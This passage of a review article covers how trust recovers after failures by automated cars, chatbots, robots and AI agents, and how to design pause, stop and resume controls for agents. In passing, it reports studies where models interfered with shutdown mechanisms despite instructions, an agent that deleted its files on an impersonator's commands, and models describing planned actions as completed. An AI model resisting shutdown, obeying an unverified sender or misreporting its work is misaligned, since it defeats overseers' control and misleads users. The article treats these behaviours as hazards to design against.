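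Ebinger and colleagues worry that drivers miss out on the benefits of automation while their trust recovers. I worry more about how fully it recovered. The car had left its lane twice within a few minutes, nobody had explained why, and the drivers had no reason to think anyone had fixed the fault. About ten minutes of good driving is weak evidence that such a fault has gone. In the simulation it had gone, so the drivers' trust happened to match what the car could do.

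Drivers' trust ratings fell by an average of 35 per cent after the late failure and 31 per cent after the early one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both drops are close to the 30 per cent in the simple rule, but this is partly a coincidence, because the percentages would be larger if the scale had started at 0 instead of 1. The result doesn't rule out Guo and Yang's model, because with about 20 drivers in each group, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 19 percentage points larger after a late failure to 12 points larger after an early one. The late failure also came only about eight minutes later than the early one.

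### When answers and actions differ

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) tested how 38 people responded to two failures that affected a simulated car's screens but not its driving. Participants did a word search on paper while the car drove itself along a motorway. On one trip, the displays failed to show the turn signals as the car overtook. On another, a message addressed to the driver by name said that hackers had encrypted their personal data and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. A third trip had no failure. None of the trips included a request for the driver to take over.

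People's answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three trips, but some of their actions did. Nobody took over on the trip without a failure, while six people did after the missing turn signals and nine did after the ransom message. Significantly fewer people went back to the word search after the ransom message (24) than after the missing signals (32).

Payre and colleagues write in their discussion that stated trust dropped after both failures, but their comparison between trips doesn't support this. They found that drivers who took over reported lower trust than those who didn't. The drivers answered the questions after the trip, so it is unclear whether low trust led them to take over. It is also unclear what they distrusted, since only one of the six who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing signals.

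About three-quarters of the drivers let the car keep driving after the ransom message. Their trust may have been well calibrated, with the steering judged separately from the screen, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Some drivers may instead have been too busy with the message to think about the steering. Taking over wasn't necessary, and one person who did crashed four seconds after the message appeared. But a driver who has just learned that hackers have broken into her car's systems can't be sure that they have left the steering alone.

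When people do nothing, their behaviour is even harder to interpret. In *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), people rode in a real car that seemed to drive itself, though an experimenter was steering from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads they moved to a test track, where the car ahead suddenly revealed a cardboard box. The test car either braked to a halt in front of the box or swerved around it and then stopped. Of the 34 people whose behaviour the researchers could analyse, 11 reached for the wheel and only two intervened.

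Britten and colleagues conclude that most people trusted the car, although they didn't ask participants about trust. Participants knew that someone in the back could take control in an emergency, so they may have trusted that person rather than the car. The manoeuvres were also fairly gentle, and 12 people weren't looking ahead when the manoeuvres began.

Still, this is one of the few experiments in which a machine stopped for a good reason that people could see. People may react differently when the reason is less obvious. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler in which more than half of drivers intervened while an automated car was bringing itself to a safe state.

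### A chatbot that cannot help

An AI agent halting is more like a chatbot breaking down than a car swerving. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people ask a chatbot three banking or insurance questions. For some, the chatbot failed on the first, second or third question by asking them to rephrase and then saying it couldn't help. Half the participants had questions that people considered riskier and more complex.

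The table shows participants' overall trust in the chatbot at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows what the simple rule gives for the same sequence of successes and failures, starting from 0.8.

| When the chatbot failed | Trust, high-stakes questions | Trust, low-stakes questions | Simple rule (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.85 |
| First question | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
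| Second question | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.62 |
| Third question | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.59 |

Later failures damaged trust more than earlier ones, as the simple rule predicts, but the effect was larger than predicted. Guo and Yang's model predicts no such pattern because it depends only on the totals. The stakes made no significant difference.

A chatbot that fails on one question in three deserves less trust than one that never fails, so some of the loss of trust is justified. The effect of when the failure came is harder to justify, because all three groups saw the same chatbot answer two questions and miss one, and nothing suggested that it was getting better or worse. Participants also rated it straight after the last question, so those who had just seen it fail had no time to calm down. A rating a day later might show a smaller effect.

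Følstad and colleagues also asked about trust after each question and describe a "bounce-back". Trust averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 for the failed question and between 5.0 and 6.1 for the next one. I don't think this shows much recovery, because they asked whether people could depend on the chatbot for that particular question, and a chatbot that gave no answer was bound to score about 1. The overall ratings are more informative. Even after two good answers, people who had seen an early failure gave lower ratings than people who had seen none.

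### Explanations and apologies

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that had a good reason not to help. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, which declined to come when they called it halfway through. In both versions of the game, the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building, but it gave this reason to only half of the players. It told the rest only that it was busy. After 30 seconds it came back and worked normally.

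| Trust in the robot (1–10) | "I'm busy" | Explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust, but people who received it had almost fully recovered their trust by the end. Since the robot made the same decision in both versions, the lasting loss of trust in the first group was a mistake that a sentence of explanation could have prevented. But "I'm busy" is also rather rude, so tone may explain some of the difference. A polite refusal without a reason would have been a better comparison.

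The explanation helped less on a longer questionnaire, where trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without it and by 5.8 points with it. The two drops are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant.

Apologies seem to restore some lost trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed to deliver materials, then rose to 65.6 after it displayed a sad face and apologised. This recovered 44 per cent of the loss, although some of that recovery might have happened without an apology.

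Research is less clear on which words best restore trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility restored more trust than a denial, and a denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. But Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations worked best when the robot blamed its failure on outside causes. Such an explanation is useful if it is true, but if the robot was at fault, it would persuade people to trust a machine that will fail again.

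According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that tried to repair trust in a simpler way. This reaction seems sensible, since each new failure is evidence that the last apology changed nothing.

The content of an explanation probably matters for the same reason. The delivery robots in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) give either a short explanation, such as that they mixed up the room numbers, or a longer one, such as that their camera was smudged and a staff member has since cleaned it. The longer explanation, if true, gives people a reason to expect better deliveries, while the shorter one covers only what went wrong.

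Good performance after a failure restored trust most reliably in these studies. It works more slowly than an apology but is harder to fake. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study recovered their trust without any explanation or apology, and the robot in Webb and colleagues' study regained some trust even after its curt refusal.

### Rejecting a system that is better than the alternative

Distrusting a system is clearly a mistake when people choose something worse instead. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between forecasts by a statistical model and by a person, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

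The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A 2023 replication by Cheng and Chouldechova mostly confirmed this but had problems reproducing it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

If the effect holds for AI agents, people might be more willing to use an agent that they can pause and correct, even if they rarely do so. But none of these experiments tested halting a task that is under way, which is different from adjusting a forecast. The traveller should also compare her own error rate with the agent's, a comparison that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants got wrong. If she enters the wrong month more often than the agent does, she would be better off using the agent and checking its dates.

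### A cautious halt compared with a failure

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends e-mails or changes files, people also have to judge whether it should have acted at all. An agent can therefore lose trust by correctly doing something its user didn't want.

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants compared agents that differed in how well they worked and in how far they stepped in without being asked. When the agents worked equally well, participants chose the one that matched their preference about stepping in for 88.3 per cent of their choices. Returning to the preferred behaviour didn't always restore trust. One participant said that after one wrong action an agent has to "consistently behave well for a long time".

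This suggests that an agent could earn trust by stopping where its user would want it to, but experiments that directly compare an agent's cautious stop with a failure are hard to find. Webb and colleagues studied a robot that refused for a good reason, but didn't compare it with one that made a mistake. Følstad and colleagues studied a chatbot that admitted it couldn't help, but not one that gave a wrong answer.

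To fill the gap, researchers could have an agent reach the same ambiguous hotel date in every session. Depending on the session, it would stop and explain its doubt, stop without giving a reason, or carry on and book the wrong month. They could then ask participants how likely they are to delegate a similar task again, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) does for five kinds of failure, and give them a second task to see whether they delegate it.

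Some of the halts would have to be unnecessary, because an agent that stops only when something is wrong will look better than one that books the wrong hotel. Real agents will sometimes stop to ask about a date that was correct. After several pointless questions, people may reasonably conclude that the agent can't tell a real problem from a harmless one.

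## Designing pause and stop controls around these reactions

Designers can make each halt easier to deal with, even though they can't guarantee that an agent will halt only when something is wrong. Suppose the traveller's agent has to buy a flight for 12 May, book a hotel, and e-mail the itinerary to a colleague. It has bought the flight and is booking the hotel for 12 June when she notices the wrong month. She needs six things from the agent's controls between then and when it resumes work, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

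| Control | Reaction it addresses | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate commands to pause, redirect and stop | Fear that stepping in will lose the agent's work | Comments from first-time users, but no direct test |
| Immediate confirmation | Mistaking silence for a failure | An experiment on progress updates, but not on pausing |
| A safe stopping point | Surprise when something happens after the stop | Inferred from industrial practice |
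| A list of what is done, undone and pending | Losing track of the task | Experiments on displays that combined several features |
| A way to reverse effects | Worry about being stuck with a mistake | Inferred |
| A clear resume step | Forgetting the plan | Inferred from memory research; a benchmark tests only the agent |

### Commands to pause, redirect and stop

The traveller may want to pause the agent while she checks the date, redirect it because she knows the date is wrong, or end the task because she has decided not to travel. If the only button is labelled "stop", she can't tell whether pressing it will discard the hotels the agent has already compared. For a similar reason, some first-time users of Manus held back from sending new instructions.

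Three buttons could slow down someone in a hurry, so it may be better to show one large pause button and offer the other choices once the agent has halted. The traveller can still shut the agent down a second after pausing it, but if she shuts it down first, she may be unable to recover its place in the task.

A typed "stop" should work as well as the button, so the program around the model has to act on the message, just as it enforces approval prompts.

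Telling the model to allow a shutdown is less dependable. *The Law of Stop* cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. But the situations were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent.

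Agents can also obey too readily. In another case in the article, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. An agent that takes commands by message therefore has to check who sent them, although it could reasonably require less proof of identity to pause than to delete anything.

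### Confirming that the command arrived

After pressing pause, the traveller needs to know that the system received the command and whether the agent has stopped yet. If the agent is in the middle of a step, it may take several seconds to stop. A label could read "Pausing after this step" and change to "Paused" when nothing is running. If the screen shows nothing, she may think the button is broken, or close the browser and lose the record of what the agent did.

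Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested how people react when an assistant works in silence. Forty-five people sat in a mock-up of a car and made requests to a voice assistant based on a language model. A typical request was to navigate to the address of a Mr Bergheim, which was in an e-mail, and add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10 per cent.

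One version of the assistant acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it had finished. The other announced its planned steps and the result of each, aloud and on a screen. Each participant used both versions, sometimes while sitting still and sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

The version with updates seemed faster to people, by 1.01 standard deviations. It also scored better on user experience (by 0.54), trust (by 0.38) and task load (lower by 0.26). If the differences between the two versions followed a bell curve, about 84 per cent of comparisons would favour the updates on speed, but only about 60 per cent would on task load. Still, the updates notably didn't increase task load, even though people had more to listen to while driving.

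Both versions acknowledged the request at the start, so one acknowledgement evidently isn't enough for a long wait. If the traveller's agent needs 20 seconds to reach a stopping point, it should show what it is finishing. Once it has paused, it has no progress to report, so a steady "Paused" label should be enough.

Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test a pause, so applying their result to one is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because they cite earlier research in which users of voice interfaces took a delay to mean the system had failed. Someone who has just seen an agent make a mistake has even more reason to suspect a failure.

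In interviews, participants said they would want detailed updates from a new assistant and fewer updates as it proved reliable. They would still want detailed ones for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. By that standard, an agent should give a full account when someone stops it, even if it normally gives few updates.

### A safe stopping point

Designers can't rely on a single rule for stop controls, because neither aborting immediately nor finishing the current step is safest in every case. When a traveller stops an agent that is booking a hotel, the agent may have just sent the form. Cutting the connection then won't cancel the booking and may lose the confirmation number. But if the agent is about to send the form, finishing the step would make the booking that the traveller wants to prevent.

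One workable rule is that a paused agent starts no new action that affects anything outside itself, waits for a reply to any action already sent, and records the result. The program can do this by checking for a pause command just before sending each action.

Factories have long distinguished between kinds of stop. *The Law of Stop* describes a machinery standard that distinguishes cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. Chemical plants generally need an orderly shutdown, because an abrupt one can release heat, pressure or reactive material that the running process kept under control.

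Agents are also hard to stop completely. The article lists six places where someone could stop an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. If the model stops producing text, instructions it has already issued may still run. If the program loses access to one tool, it may try another. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs of what happened.

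A "Paused" label can therefore be false. If the traveller sees it and then receives a booking confirmation, she has good reason to distrust the label next time. The program should display "Paused" only after checking every connection the agent uses to act, and should display a notice if it can't check one.

### A list of what is done, undone and pending

The traveller now has to find out what state the agent left things in. A short list would save her from reconstructing it from the agent's log:

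| Job | State | What she can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight, 12 May | Paid | Keep it, or request a refund under the airline's rules |
| Hotel, arriving 12 June | Form sent, no reply yet | Check with the hotel before booking again |
| E-mail to colleague | Not started | Nothing needed |

The second row matters most. If the agent reported the hotel as "not booked" because it hadn't received a confirmation, she might book another room and pay for both. The list needs a category for unconfirmed items.

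The program should build the list from its own record of actions and the responses it received from other websites. A model asked to summarise its work may omit actions or report planned actions as completed ones. A model's own account proves little, as OpenClaw's claim to remember Summer Yue's instruction shows.

The list should also include choices the agent made without asking, such as picking a room that she can't cancel. Tests of similar displays by Pu and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues suggest that such a list would help people catch mistakes.

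### Reversing effects

*The Law of Stop* calls the effects that outlast a stop a "blind spot", and gives messages, payments and changed records as examples.

A single "undo" button would lead users to expect more than most agents can deliver. An agent can restore a file if it kept a copy, but it can only ask a hotel to cancel a booking, and it can't undo a colleague's having read an e-mail. More specific labels, such as "restore the file" or "ask the hotel to cancel", would tell the traveller what to expect. Cancelling also has consequences, so the agent should first show her the fee and wait for her approval.

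Some actions should be undone together. If the agent has also put the June hotel in her calendar, cancelling the booking alone would leave a misleading entry. A review by Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that users can reverse each group as a unit.

Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that people might let an agent do more if they could undo its mistakes. But they might also read approval prompts less carefully. An experiment could measure both effects by giving only some users a reliable way to undo the agent's actions and planting the same errors in the agent's work for everyone.

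### Resuming the task

The agent should resume only when the traveller tells it to, not when she types a question or closes a panel. Before it continues, it should show her the current goal, its next action, and anything that changed during the pause, such as an expired fare or a form she edited.

This would also help her resume the task later. In Altmann and Trafton's theory, a cue helps someone resume a goal only if they linked the two before turning away, so the pause screen could invite her to type a short note such as "check the flight date too". If she comes back the next morning, her own note may help more than the agent's summary.

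The agent also has to work from the corrected request. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with a benchmark called InterruptBench, based on 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. The researchers changed each request so that it lacked a requirement, contained a mistake or included an unwanted detail. A simulated user then put this right when the agent was about 60 per cent of the way through. These are the success rates when the user added a missing requirement:

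| Model | Without the added requirement | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Even the best model failed almost half the tasks after receiving everything it needed. It did about equally well when the user corrected a mistake, succeeding in 54 per cent of tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

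The results don't show how much harm the interruption did, because no agent in the comparison received the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard even without an interruption. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the simulated users' messages, which may have given it an advantage in understanding them.

A resume screen should show the values currently entered in the task's forms. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. The traveller's agent could likewise accept the new month but leave June in the hotel form. She needs to see the dates in the form itself, because the agent's assurance that it has understood wouldn't reveal the error.

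Most agents that succeeded adapted within about ten actions, and success rates levelled off after that. If that holds elsewhere, the traveller should pay closest attention just after resuming, and an agent still struggling after ten actions could reasonably pause and ask for help.

The researchers also spread the missing information over as many as three interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 then completed 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 55 per cent when it needed only one added requirement. The messages differed between the two tests, so this is only weak evidence that people should collect their corrections and send them together, which a pause would let them do.

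DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2 to 20.6 per cent after the third message, a difference of one task out of 165. The paper interprets this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

### What an agent should say when someone stops it

A good message might read: "Paused at 10:04. The flight is paid for. The hotel has not yet confirmed the booking for 12 June. Nothing more will happen until you press Continue." It reports the state of the task and tells the traveller how to resume it, without questioning the decision to pause.

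The message shouldn't appeal to the user's feelings. About 30 per cent of people left a robot on when it begged them to, and an agent left running in the middle of a task could do real damage. A less obvious problem is hinting that there is more to come, which is how the companion chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people longest. It suggested that it had one more thing to say. An agent could have the same effect without any emotional language by announcing that it had just found a much better hotel.

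Sometimes an agent has a good reason to object. A warning that the hotel is still processing a payment could save the traveller from paying twice. The program should halt first and then display the warning, so that it informs her next decision without delaying the stop. The warning should also be specific enough for her to check.

Apologies need care because they can restore trust whether or not the agent will do better next time. A true explanation, such as "The conference page gives dates for two events, and the agent used the wrong one", would help the user more than "I'm so sorry".

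According to *The Law of Stop*, the US states of Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid operators of companion chatbots from making statements designed to discourage users from taking a break. A California bill called the PAUSE Act, which did not pass, covered stops triggered by the system itself. If a user twice expressed a credible crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill would also have barred operators from describing the pause as a punishment.

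These rules cover companion chatbots. A similar rule for agents would serve some purpose, even though an agent that books hotels is unlikely to beg users not to shut it down. Companies that charge by usage have a commercial reason to keep an agent running.

### More prompts or more attention

Each approval prompt gives a person a chance to stop a bad action, but people pay less attention to frequent prompts. If c is the share of dangerous actions that reach a person for approval, and r is the share of those that she refuses, she stops a share c × r of all dangerous actions.

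When an agent asks for approval of every action, people see all the dangerous ones, so the share stopped equals the share they refuse. Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused 13.6 per cent of planted commands. Suppose a program instead passes on only the actions that look risky and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. People would then need to refuse more than 17 per cent of the dangerous actions they were shown (0.136/0.8) to stop a larger share overall.

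Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not raise r by itself. A designer who removes prompts therefore also has to make the remaining ones worth reading.

The agent could open pages and compare prices without prompting the traveller, but show a prompt before each payment that states the dates, the total and the cancellation terms. This prompt should look different from the agent's routine notices, and its design could vary to slow the habituation that Vance and colleagues found with security warnings.

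Another drawback of removing prompts is that a user who has approved nothing for twenty minutes may know little about the task when it requires her input. Asking her to review a plan at the start would keep her informed with a single prompt, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. She would still need a pause button for anything the plan didn't mention, but unlike a prompt, the button wouldn't take her attention until she wanted to use it.

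### A gentle ending that doesn't seem alive

The students in Oberlender and Erel's experiment were less upset when a robot arm folded itself up than when it collapsed, but they also found the folding arm more lifelike. If people hesitate to stop machines that seem alive, a gentle shutdown could make the next shutdown harder for them, though the experiment didn't test this.

The folding arm ended its movement in an orderly way, but it also looked like a creature going to sleep. Designers may be able to make software stop in an orderly way without making it look alive. A line such as "Saving the list of hotels, 3 of 4" shows that the agent is keeping the work, and is unlikely to make anyone feel sorry for it. A cartoon face that closes its eyes would give the traveller no useful information.

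Escalators show that a machine can stop gradually without seeming alive. *The Law of Stop* describes a "glide stop" on Washington's escalators that slows the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders don't fall. The emergency button stops them immediately. An agent could similarly block new actions at once, then save files and close connections. The user would get both an immediate stop and an orderly ending without having to choose between them.

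An experiment could show some users a plain progress line at each shutdown and others a sleepy character, to test whether the character makes people more reluctant to stop the agent. If it does, the users who see it should become slower to stop the agent over several sessions.

### An easy stop at the wrong moment

Even a simple stop button can go unused. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until an employee arrived, and the man died ten days later.

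The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, and so may the publicity about the death, but two incidents are too few to separate their effects.

Trained people also leave stops unused. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. *The Law of Stop* cites a finding that pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

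Making a stop control more prominent can also cause harm. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

The case for making a pause cheap is easy to put in numbers. If p is the chance that something is wrong, D is the time that stopping would save if it is, and C is the time that stopping costs, a person should stop when:

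p × D > C

If a wrong hotel booking would take a traveller two hours to sort out, and pausing the agent delays her by 30 seconds, she should pause it whenever she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 0.4 per cent. If she can only shut the agent down and lose 20 minutes of work, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

The formula assumes that pausing does no damage, which is false for tasks that are hard to leave half done, such as moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It would be better to keep the button visible and let the user press it at any time, since she may have spotted a real error. The agent could then finish the current customer's records before halting, and put new orders on hold. The screen could show how many records the agent has moved and how long the shop can safely wait.

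Companies can also divide the authority to stop. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. With an AI agent, a company could allow anyone who sees a problem to pause it, while only the person responsible for the task could end it or reverse its effects. This would make it easier to speak up without letting everyone cancel a day's work.

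### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but an agent that books holidays would probably fall outside the category.

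These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 mentions one human reaction, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It says overseers should be able to remain aware of this bias, but awareness may not be enough. The students in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment knew which permissions to refuse and still came to accept many of them.

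*The Law of Stop* criticises the Act for leaving "safe state" undefined. The Act also doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or who may allow the system to restart. The missing restart rules matter a good deal to users, because a stop is nearly useless if the system resumes with the same fault.

Other countries require even less. The article examines forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system while it is running.

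Non-binding guidance from an expert meeting in Singapore in May 2026 is closer to the controls described here. It says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with these controls. It also recommends that developers let people redirect an agent without ending the task. The principle containing these recommendations is almost entirely about what the agent must allow. The guidance discusses people mainly under a separate principle on human oversight, which warns about approval fatigue and suggests reserving human decisions for risky or irreversible actions.

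*The Law of Stop* focuses more on the person at the button. It describes overseers who defer to a machine when it is wrong, override it when it is right, and lose concentration when little happens. It also warns that a company may keep a person in charge as a "liability sponge", who takes the blame without real control. A stop button could make this worse for the traveller if it doesn't show her what the agent is doing, because the company can still say that she could have pressed it.

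The article's main remedies are legal, however. They would require every company that controls part of an agent to maintain a way to stop it, and to agree on a plan for doing so before the agent goes into use. Emergency orders to halt an agent would have to state the conditions for resuming.

The article analyses 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models classified. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent and the system was an agent, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. If so, clearer labels and better wording would not have helped in most of those cases, because there was no working control to label. As with other incident reports, though, the data mostly leave out stops that worked.

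Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a company policy from 2022, requires developers to make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also state how long it takes for switching off a feature to take effect everywhere.
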